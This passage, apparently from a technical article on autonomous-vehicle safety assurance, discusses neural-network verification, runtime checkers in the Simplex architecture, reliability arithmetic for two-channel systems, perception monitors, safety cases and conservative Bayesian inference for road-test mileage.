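The difficulty of each proof may have been a better guide to crashes than whether the proof succeeded. The two verified controllers that crashed most were also the only two for which Verisig needed the narrower 0.2-centimetre pieces. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that such networks may be less robust to input changes. Seven controllers are too few to show that this holds in general, but other studies could easily record the same information.

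After the drives, the researchers imitated the faults they had seen by removing five lidar rays near the corner in simulation. Four controllers then drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with zero, four, nine and nine out of ten real runs in the uncovered hallway. The simulator could therefore be used to predict roughly which controllers would crash, once the real drives had shown which fault to simulate. The researchers still could not train a controller that coped with that fault.

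### Modelling what the sensors detect

Researchers have since added reflections to the model. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps an idealised sensor model and trains a classifier on real data to predict which lidar rays will fail. Verisig can then analyse the sensor model and classifier together, and the case studies include a racing car of the same type. The resulting guarantee can cover reflections only if the classifier's predictions match real hallways.

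Cameras are harder to model because no short formula gives the image a camera will record. One approach is to describe the scene as a set of triangles and calculate the image from each position. Mitra and colleagues report that this took about an hour even for synthetic roads with up to 800 triangle edges.

Another approach is to train a network to generate an image for each vehicle position, then join it to the controller. The combined network takes a position and gives a steering command, so a verifier handles only a few inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Early versions used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which also take random numbers to represent everything else that varies. A proof can cover a range of these numbers, but nobody can say which weather or lighting the range corresponds to. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025)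 avoids the random numbers by using a model that generates a single image for each state, which is easier to analyse but leaves out the variation.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the random numbers with a few physical quantities, such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The method also lets the conditions change independently at every step, which is more cautious than assuming the light stays constant.

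They tested the method on a simulated emergency-braking task. They divided the possible starting states into small cells, searched each cell for a crash, and tried to prove the remaining cells safe. They call a cell resolved if they found a crash or a proof. On a version of the task with greyscale images from an existing GAN, the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states unresolved, and the new method resolved all of them. With colour images from their own generator, it resolved over 80%. Nobody had previously reported results for the colour version.

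Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on a simulator's images, so their proofs apply to the simulated road. Extending the proofs to a real road would require photographing it from known positions in known lighting and comparing the photographs with the generated images. The researchers accept that the guarantee depends on how closely the two match. They also cite evidence that failures found in learned world models can occur in real systems. Such models can therefore help engineers find faults, because each suspected failure can be tested on the real vehicle.

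### Deriving a requirement for perception

Engineers can also avoid modelling images by using a "perception contract", a limit on how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. They then prove that the rest of the vehicle stays safe as long as the contract holds.

In the lane example, after many steps the car can be at most e + 2w from the lane centre. If w is 0.05 metres, the car stays within its 0.668-metre margin for any perception error e up to 0.568 metres. "Stay in the lane" thus becomes a precise requirement for the network, and nobody has to define a lane marking in pixels.

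This requirement again concerns real images, so engineers have to test the network on images taken from known positions. By the rule of three, if it commits no violations on 3,000 representative images, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of images violate the contract. At ten images a second, that still allows an average of one violation every 100 seconds. Engineers therefore need far more images, or a proof that tolerates occasional violations.

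The permitted error can also vary with the vehicle's position and surroundings. If no workable contract fits the data for every condition, engineers can narrow the conditions until one fits. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers used this procedure to find the ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which an automated landing system is safe. The resulting operational design domain is based partly on a proof and partly on labelled images.

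Other methods allow for perception failures and calculate how likely they are to cause an accident. Researchers measure how often the network makes mistakes on a labelled dataset and use these rates as probabilities in a model of the vehicle. The result depends heavily on whether mistakes occur together. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 2% of images, and the car crashes only if the network misses her in five successive images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in any given five images is about three in a billion. But successive images look very similar, and if the network misses a particular pedestrian in either all five images or none, the chance is 2%. Mitra and colleagues point out that many of these techniques treat each image separately. Uber's software misjudged the pedestrian in Tempe for more than four seconds, so this simplification could make a car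 look much safer than it is.

The guaranteed probabilities of safety can still be low. One surveyed method guarantees 75% for a simulated racing car with noisy lidar. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) combine verification with training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They gradually enlarge the region in which the controller must work and use statistical checks to confirm that it is safe there. These checks rely on sampled behaviour, so they are closer to testing than to proof.

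### Measuring the simulation gap

The equations of motion also need checking. In the lane example, w allows for wind and bumps, but it could also allow for errors in the equations. If engineers can show that the real car is never more than w from its predicted position after one step, a proof that includes w applies to the real car.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) estimate such a bound from data in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. They compare simple equations for a small wheeled robot with a detailed simulator that includes random variation, running the simulator 1,000 times from each sampled state. For states in between, they assume the difference changes smoothly and estimate from the data how fast it can change. They then use the bound to design the controller.

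An earlier controller, whose design ignored the simulator's randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the new one hit none. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because it covers only the safety of the robot's average path, with about 96% confidence. If half the runs passed an obstacle 10 centimetres too far to the left and half 10 centimetres too far to the right, the average path would have no error even if every run on one side crashed.

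The published bound is also hard to interpret. It allows an error of about 0.11 in each position coordinate per step, but the robot can travel at most 0.01 in a step. No controller could reliably steer around obstacles if errors that large occurred, so the clean simulated runs are better evidence than the stated guarantee.

Both sides of this comparison are computer models. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, and leave using real-world data to measure the gap to future work. On a real road, the assumption of smooth change would also need checking. A car's grip can change within a metre at the edge of a patch of ice, and a lidar return can vanish when the beam moves from a painted wall to a glass door. Measurements on either side of such an edge would not reveal how large the error is unless one was taken in the right place.

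Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) describe in *Safety in Autonomous Driving* how their team simulated more than 1,000 variations of a scene in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of an automated car, and found several dozen safety violations. They then repeated selected cases on a test track with the real car and a robotic dummy. The car generally behaved as it had in simulation, including in several unsafe runs and one collision, but its path differed significantly from the simulated one. An error bound wide enough to cover those differences might be too loose to prove anything useful about driving in a narrow lane.

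Measurements of perception also go out of date when developers retrain the network. Mitra and colleagues list transferring a proof from one version of a network to the next as an open problem.

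## Provable checkers placed around learned components

Retraining a neural network can invalidate any proof about it. Engineers can instead leave the network unproved and limit what it can make the vehicle do. The network proposes an action, and a small conventional program, the checker, tests it against a safety rule. If the action breaks the rule, the checker switches control to a simple fallback, such as braking to a stop. Only the checker and the fallback need proofs, and those proofs stay valid when the network changes.

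Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) credit it to their co-author Lui Sha, who developed it for control systems.

### One control cycle

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) towards a stopped truck. Its computer runs ten cycles a second, its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 3 metres before the brakes respond and 18.75 while braking, so the fallback needs 21.75 metres. Each cycle has four steps:

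1. The network proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
2. The checker calculates where that action would put the car at the end of the cycle.
3. It works out whether the fallback could still stop the car from there.
4. If so, the car carries out the action. If not, the fallback starts immediately.

When the truck is 24 metres away, holding speed would bring the car to 22.5 metres from it, so the checker accepts that command. In the next cycle, holding speed would bring the car to 21 metres, which is too close, so the fallback starts at 22.5 metres and the car stops with 0.75 metres to spare. A checker that waited until the car was already too close would start braking at 21 metres, and the car would hit the truck at about 3 m/s (7 mph).

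The proof is by induction. Every action the checker accepts leaves the car in a state from which the fallback still works, so the fallback is available in the next cycle too. For moving traffic, a safe-distance formula can replace the simple stopping distance.

Braking to a stop is a crude fallback, especially on a freeway, where a stationary car is a hazard. Bansal and colleagues therefore have the network replan first. The checker sends it the obstacle's location, and the fallback takes over only if the new plan also fails the check. In simulations where the car had failed to detect an obstacle in its lane, replanning let the car finish the route in 29 of 39 runs.

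### Uses in aircraft and cars

The US Air Force's F-16s carry an automatic system that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then hands control back. The pilot corresponds to the neural network, as the part whose behaviour nobody can guarantee.

Ground-collision avoidance is one of several examples in the aviation standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the international standards organisation ASTM wrote mainly for drones. The standard requires the checker to act at a threshold inside the limits that the aircraft must never cross. The gap must allow for detecting the problem, starting the fallback and completing the recovery. Developers must also work out where both the checker and the fallback are reliable, and use the system only there. Developers who meet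 these requirements can upgrade the network after certification with few changes to the approval.

Some road vehicles have a similar layout. NVIDIA describes its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end network alongside "a parallel classical safety stack". In that description, NVIDIA mentions redundancy and guardrails but no proof. The driver must still supervise.

Waymo (2026) calls the layer that checks its cars' trajectories "non-negotiable". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". But Waymo's checking layer is itself AI-based, so it is not the small, provable program that the Simplex argument requires.

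### Why the two probabilities can be multiplied

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) calculated how much a simple second channel can improve reliability. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no faults.

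Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random occasion when the system has to act. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that its design has at least one fault that could cause a dangerous failure.

If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The system can therefore fail only if A fails on this occasion and B is imperfect:

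P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails once in 10,000 occasions and B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in a million occasions.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels would underestimate how often both fail together, because the same situations tend to be hard for both. Suppose it rains heavily in 1% of situations, and each of two perception systems fails in 1% of those and never otherwise. Each system then fails once in 10,000 situations, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of once in 100 million. But even if their failures in heavy rain are unrelated, they fail together once in a million situations, 100 times as often.

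Littlewood and Rushby's product avoids this error because B's design either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the situation. Learning that it has one would not help predict whether A will fail in a particular rainstorm.

The result of one failure in a million is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and the system never fails this way, and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as once in 10,000 occasions in every car with that checker. A fleet's failure rate would therefore not necessarily match the average.

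Testers can estimate p_A by running the main channel in representative conditions, but they have to judge p_B from how simple the checker is and how thorough its proofs are. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for p_B, but acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such values.

Both channels can also fail because the engineers misunderstood what the system had to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for such common causes and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value. In the example, this raises the bound from one in a million to 11 in a million. Improving either channel would then lower the bound only slightly.

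### When the checker shares the network's blind spots

A checker in a vehicle must detect obstacles before it can apply rules to them. If it gets their positions from the car's neural networks, it will approve driving into anything the networks miss. Even if the checker's code is perfect, the accuracy of its inputs varies from one situation to the next. Littlewood and Rushby say this accuracy is a matter of reliability, not perfection, so multiplying the learned component's probability of failure by the checker's probability of imperfection no longer covers the whole risk.

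The calculation for a main channel that runs continuously uses failure rates and adds a term for anything the channel shares with its checker. Suppose the main channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. A checker with a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect would reduce this to at most once in a million hours. But if a fifth of the failures come from perception that the checker also relies on, and the checker misses them, those alone occur once in 50,000 hours. The checker then reduces the rate of dangerous failures by a factor of about five instead of 100.

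In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the shared network by using lidar and geometry. Their checker examines each vertical column of lidar points. Successive points on a flat road are almost level with each other, while points on an obstacle rise steeply, so a sharp change in angle marks the start of an obstacle. The checker doesn't classify what it finds, so Uber's changing labels in Tempe would not have affected it. However, its proof applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered a pedestrian crossing the road.

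The geometry gives the greatest distance at which the checker is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. If D is the distance left for stopping, a the car's braking and L the delay before it brakes, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For a simulated car approaching the back of a sedan, Bansal and colleagues get a limit of 17.7 m/s (40 mph), which corresponds to a D of about 21 metres. They assume braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of only 0.01 seconds. With a delay of half a second, the limit would be 14.4 m/s (32 mph).

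They then ran the detector on recordings from Waymo cars in 16 clear-weather scenes. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses among 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. After inspecting all 163 by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the software had split into two objects. They concluded that the detector had missed nothing. This is encouraging, but the 7,565 obstacles include the same objects in successive frames, so there were far fewer independent tests. The checker still shares the lidar with the main channel, so a failed sensor could blind both.

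### Missed hazards and needless stops

A more sensitive checker misses fewer hazards but causes more needless stops. In the *Synergistic Simplex* simulations, Bansal and colleagues placed an obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no danger. Using the network alone, the car finished the route in all ten runs. With the lidar checker added, it finished in only one, because the checker kept braking for the obstacle.

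Bansal and colleagues then let the checker use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, and the car finished seven runs. They allow this because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other, and because a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger. But both outputs come from one end-to-end model that uses the same camera and lidar. If glare made the model both miss a stopped car and misplace the lane boundary, the checker might only ease off the accelerator. Their guarantee excludes cases where both outputs are wrong, and they accept the higher risk in those cases.

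Littlewood and Rushby describe two aircraft incidents that show the dangers of a monitor acting when it shouldn't and of a real warning being suppressed. In 1997, an American Airlines jet went into a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as impossible, so it flagged real readings as a data fault and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel although there was plenty in other tanks. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel warning, but another computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers did this to prevent false alarms.

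Even a tiny error rate can cause many needless stops, because a checker makes many decisions. One that runs ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks would stop the car about every 28 hours, or every 700 miles at 25 mph. If the network makes an error that requires a stop only once in a million miles, the car would make about 1,400 needless stops for every necessary one. Waiting to confirm an alarm before braking reduces false alarms but uses up stopping distance, as in Tempe, where Uber's one-second delay used 20 metres.

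Developers have to measure on the road how often the car stops needlessly, because this depends on how often it meets steam, spray, plastic bags and vehicles parked close to its lane. The harm from each stop also depends on how closely other drivers follow. The proof for the lidar checker covers how it separates obstacles from the ground, but not the parts of the software that suppress false detections.

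A developer can measure the rate of needless stops without an enormous fleet. By the rule of three, 30,000 miles without one would show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 10,000 miles. But the lidar checker brakes only for obstacles that the network has missed, so a network update can change the rate, and the developer would have to measure it again even though the proof about the checker still held.

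### Watching the proof's assumptions

A separate monitor can warn when a proof's assumptions no longer hold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data through the system, and the network's delays and outputs.

Some assumptions can be measured directly. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth of its clear-weather value, and dense fog to a hundredth. Their simulated lidar has a clear-weather range of 100 metres, so haze would leave 10 metres and reduce the safe speed to about 12 m/s (27 mph). A car that measured visibility could slow down as it fell. Dense fog would leave one metre, which is too short for any beam to reach the road, so the proof would no longer apply at any speed. Other sensor faults are harder to detect. The lidar rays that bounced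 off shiny hallway surfaces and invalidated a proof looked the same as rays pointing into open space.

There is no such physical measure of how unfamiliar an image is, so researchers train networks to recognise unfamiliar images or to predict when another network will fail. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a YOLO object detector will miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose image network and rejects the image if they differ too much.

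On 2,693 ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted as safe, still missing about one in six. On six kinds of unfamiliar image, the average was only 34.2%. Most of these were cartoons, tattoos and other pictures that matter little to a car, but the figure for bad weather was 71.4%.

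*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) presents a monitor for driving data that detected 23.4% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate and 52.9% at 5%. If one sample in 1,000 were abnormal, the 1% setting would produce about 43 false alarms for each anomaly caught. That might be acceptable for choosing which recordings engineers should review, but not for triggering emergency stops.

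A monitor can also reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious readings before it warns. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between the delay in detecting a change and the average time between false alarms. If the checker's proof relies on the monitor's warning, the stopping distance has to include the distance travelled during that delay, which at 15 m/s is 15 metres for each second.

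## Combining proofs, tests and road data in one safety argument

A proof about braking distance and a record of miles without an injury have no common unit, so developers can't add them up. They combine them in a safety case, which is usually a tree of claims. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until a particular proof, test or set of records can support each one. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that engineers must also state why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

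### A safety case for a shuttle

Suppose a town wants to run ten driverless shuttles on a loop between a station and a hospital, in daylight and at up to 20 mph. Neural networks detect road users and plan the driving, and a simple lidar checker can stop the shuttle. A small safety case could start with the top claim that the shuttles are acceptably safe for passengers and everyone else on this loop, and divide it into six claims.

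| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle can stop within 15 metres from any permitted speed | A proof from the equations of braking, and brake tests | A full shuttle on a wet road starts braking within half a second, at 4 m/s² or more |
| 2. The checker detects anything in the shuttle's path at 15 metres | Lidar geometry, and labelled recordings from the loop | The recordings include the kinds of object the shuttle will meet |
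| 3. The shuttle slows down for people who may step into its path | Simulated scenarios, weighted by how often people step out | Simulated pedestrians behave like those in the town |
| 4. The shuttle rarely brakes for nothing | 30,000 supervised miles without a needless stop | Staff recognise every needless stop, and the software stays the same |
| 5. The shuttle leaves service in fog, snow or darkness | A code review, and tests of the visibility sensor | The sensor reacts before the lidar's range falls below 15 metres |
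| 6. The shuttles injure people no more often than human drivers do | Miles in service | Every injury reaches the records, and the loop does not change |

The claims depend on each other. At 20 mph the shuttle travels 4.5 metres before it brakes and 10 metres while braking, for a total of 14.5 metres, which is consistent with claim 1. But braking at 4 m/s² could throw a standing passenger to the floor. If the engineers halve the deceleration to prevent this, the shuttle needs 24.5 metres to stop, and the checker has to detect obstacles at 25 metres instead of 15.

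The tree also shows where evidence is too thin. The 30,000 miles behind claim 4 show only that needless stops occur less than once in 10,000 miles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes an example in ISO 21448 that allows an emergency-braking system to brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Human drivers have a reported crash of any kind only about once in 500,000 miles, so the shuttle's evidence would fall far short of that standard. The town might accept a more lenient standard at 20 mph, but the safety case would need to include a justification.

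### What analysis and operation each contribute

Claim 1 covers every permitted speed, so only analysis can establish it. The brake tests are still necessary because the deceleration of 4 m/s² used in the proof comes from them.

Only road operation can show how often people step off the kerb outside the hospital, how impatient drivers react to a slow shuttle, or whether the checker brakes for steam from a vent. Simulating pedestrians helps support claim 3 once someone has counted real ones. The people counting can use a hazard analysis to decide what to look for.

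Even claim 4, which looks purely empirical, relies on a model. Once the shuttle has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had kept going. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts have to reconstruct that outcome from the data logged before the intervention. In their invented example, a log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor shows two needless interventions and two missed hazards, where a cruder log might record just four failures. Salako and Muhammad show that such a cruder log can make a system look dangerously better than it is, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

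Ladkin and Littlewood point out that statistical claims based on operating experience assume "perfect" failure detection, so the safety case should document how the operator knows that every failure was recorded. For claim 6, that could mean comparing the shuttle company's records with the hospital's.

Confidence also falls when an argument combines claims. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six claims, and the top claim depends on all of them, confidence in the top claim could be as low as 70%.

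Testing claim 6 could make up for some of this, because it measures the result directly, but it takes a long time. If each of the ten shuttles drives 100 miles a day, together they cover 365,000 miles a year. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, claim 6 needs 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take nearly 11 years. The town has to decide before the first passenger boards, so it needs a way to count the evidence for the other five claims towards the sixth.

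### Conservative Bayesian inference

Lorenzo Strigini, whose earlier work concerned how little a test can change an assessor's mind, helped develop a method for combining proofs, tests and road data in one safety argument. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

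Bayesian methods start from a prior, which describes what the assessor believes before the test, and update it with the results. A full prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend one, and when there are hardly any failures to learn from, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor makes a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most e". CBI then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

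For a test without failures, that worst prior has only two possibilities. With probability q, the vehicle just meets the goal e. Otherwise its failure rate is just above p, the pass mark. A better vehicle in the first group would be more likely to survive the test, and a worse one in the second group would be more likely to fail it, so either change would help the assessor tell them apart. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

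q(1 − e)ⁿ / [q(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the pass mark is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal is a tenth of that rate. Suppose also that, of 1,000 vehicle designs, 900 just meet the goal and 100 just miss the pass mark. If a fleet of each design drives 76 million miles, about 828 of the good designs and 44 of the bad ones will have no deaths. About 95% of the designs with no deaths will therefore be good ones.

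The table gives the miles needed to reach 95% for other starting points. In their example, Zhao and colleagues set e at a hundredth of the human rate, and their published figures of 69 and 476 million miles match the last column.

| Prior confidence q | Goal: a tenth of the human death rate | Goal: a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 76 million | 69 million |
| 0.8 | 159 million | 144 million |
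| 0.5 | 300 million | 273 million |
| 0.1 | 524 million | 476 million |

The result depends far more on q than on e. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the mileage, and with a goal of a tenth, any q below about 0.56 requires more than the classical 275 million miles. At a q of 0.95, the assessor needs no miles because they were confident enough at the start. No clean record, however long, can support a failure rate below e, because the assessor has said nothing about lower rates.

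A 95% confidence from CBI is the probability that this vehicle is good enough, given the record and the assessor's starting belief, whereas a classical 95% describes only the test. After 275 million miles without a death, the classical confidence is 95% for every assessor. With a goal of a tenth, CBI confidence should be at least 99% for an assessor who began with q at 0.9, but at least 62% for one who began with q at 0.1.

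For the shuttles' injury rate, a q of 0.9 and a goal of a tenth of the human rate reduce the requirement from 3.9 million miles to 1.1 million, or about three years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make the necessary testing feasible. But under the formula, a clean first year adds little confidence, since an assessor who ends it 95% confident must have started it about 94% confident.

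### What could justify 90%

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of earlier, similarly verified systems that turned out to be as good as intended after long service. The assessor would lower that figure if the data were doubtful and could raise it after simulated driving without failures. Zhao and colleagues expect strong prior beliefs mainly where a simple, conventional safety subsystem backs up the learned components. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that driverless software as a whole can't be expected to be free of faults, so the belief has to concern a low failure rate rather than perfection.

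The history does not exist yet for deaths. Showing that one fleet's death rate is a tenth of the human rate would take about 2.7 billion miles without a death, ten times what Waymo has driven. Even then, 29 comparable fleets would all have to succeed to show with 95% classical confidence that at least 90% of such fleets do. A q of 0.9 for deaths is therefore still an expert's judgement, even if the expert has studied the proofs carefully.

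A proved checker only partly supports that judgement. Littlewood and Rushby considered a one-in-100 chance of imperfection credible for a very simple channel, but their figure covered only the channel's design. The shuttle's injury rate also depends on brake wear, what the lidar can detect and how often other drivers hit the shuttle from behind.

Assessors can also count the same evidence twice. If developers tuned the simulator on the shuttle's supervised miles and the assessor used the simulations to justify q, n should not include those miles.

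Perhaps the most useful way to apply the formula is to work backward from the miles a company has driven to the confidence an assessor must have had beforehand to accept the claim. The company and the regulator can then argue about whether the proofs and simulations justify that much confidence.

### After a death, an update or a move

If a death occurs during testing, the least favourable prior becomes the belief that a good vehicle would be almost perfect, which makes the death strong evidence of a bad one. With q at 0.9 and a goal of a tenth, the death raises the mileage required by Zhao and colleagues' theorem from 76 million to about 1.6 billion. The classical test that allows one death requires 435 million. For the 1.6 billion figure, Zhao and colleagues assume that the best conceivable vehicle causes one death in 10¹⁵ miles. An assessor who could justify a less extreme limit would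 need fewer miles.

The method also gives one way to estimate how much of the driving record still counts after a software update. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million miles, or about five weeks of driving by Waymo's fleet. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the assessor in this example has no direct belief about how safe the new version is, only a belief about how it compares with the old one. Waymo presumably thought that its August 2025 release, which caused the school-bus failures, was no worse than the one before.

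*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers the same problem when moving to an area where difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. After 200 scenarios there without a failure, the assessor's confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to about 90%, where it levels off because more evidence from the old area can't remove the doubt about whether the two areas are comparable.

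Developers can start with a small fleet, so that they need less confidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for airliners. An aircraft type may eventually make 100 million flights or more, while its test programme might include only 1,000. But the regulator initially needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If there are no failures in that time, those flights become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet will be larger. Salako and Muhammad report that other researchers have since used CBI to work out such staged policies for driverless cars. The town could begin with two shuttles, although confidence in the safety of their first passengers would depend almost entirely on the prior.

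### What the standards and Waymo ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, is organised around the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) says that both the developer and an independent assessor check conformance. The standard lists what the case must address, including risk analysis, machine learning, maintenance and software updates. Ratiu and colleagues say it grades these prompts from mandatory to recommended and lists pitfalls. But according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it sets no pass mark, acceptable level of risk or benchmark for road tests. Two shuttles could therefore both conform even if one injured people twice as often as the other.

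ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Together, it and ISO 21448 call for developers to define acceptance criteria, which state how much risk is reasonable, and validation targets, the values that show the criteria have been met. For cars that drive themselves but may prompt a human to take over, a draft quoted in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* proposes "a similar amount of real-world test driving" as for today's best driver-assistance systems. The usual way of deriving the test distance would give an unachievable target for these more automated cars. Limiting test driving to the proposed amount makes the safety argument depend more on analysis and simulation.

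Waymo has published how it builds its safety case, but not the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives the top claim as "absence of unreasonable risk". Under that claim, Waymo groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving or the running of the service. For each test method, Waymo must argue that the pass mark is reasonable and that the evidence for meeting it is credible. It sets out these arguments in a table with columns for the method's limitations and the alternatives it rejected.

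*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. One is whether engineers have analysed the system's hazards and verified the resulting requirements. Another is how the software compares with a model of a good driver in simulated emergencies. A third is based on crash rates predicted from a mixture of real and simulated collisions, and a fourth covers monitoring after release. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules and cars that block the road.

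At Waymo, senior staff weigh the twelve results together and a Safety Board decides on the release. Waymo does not combine the results into one number because, according to Favarò and colleagues, a fully quantitative total is not currently achievable. The Safety Board also limits how many miles the fleet may drive and how those miles are divided between cities, much like the staged approach for airliners. Because Waymo doesn't publish the targets in this paper, outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing.

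### Indicators that can overturn a claim

A safety case can go wrong after release, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the argument. For example, a measurement that the camera misses 1% of pedestrians becomes an SPI only when the safety case includes a limit on how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

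For the shuttle, one indicator could be any hard stop in which the brakes deliver less than 4 m/s², which would contradict the assumption behind claim 1. Another could be how often the checker first detects an obstacle at less than 15 metres. Both are leading indicators because they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, whereas injuries are a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone, and it recommends checking whether leading indicators predict lagging ones.

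Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet has driven 50 million. A fleet exactly at the limit would have a 39% chance of at least one incident over that distance, so a single incident is only weak evidence that the fleet exceeds the limit. The chance of three or more would be only 1.4%, so three incidents would be good reason to reject the claim that the fleet meets the limit.

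Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lowering speeds or closing part of the route to grounding the fleet. They also list ways in which indicators can fail, such as warning too late or measuring the wrong thing, and propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If somebody is injured and no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold, the set of indicators was inadequate. In the school-bus case, an indicator counting cars that moved off while the stop arm was out could have triggered a warning at the first known case in September 2025.

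### Do safety cases make vehicles safer?

The most common criticism of safety cases is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a vehicle is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that if companies treat the safety case as paperwork, they are likely to write it after the design is finished, when it can no longer influence anything.

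The best-known example of people neglecting a safety analysis because of a long operating record is the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

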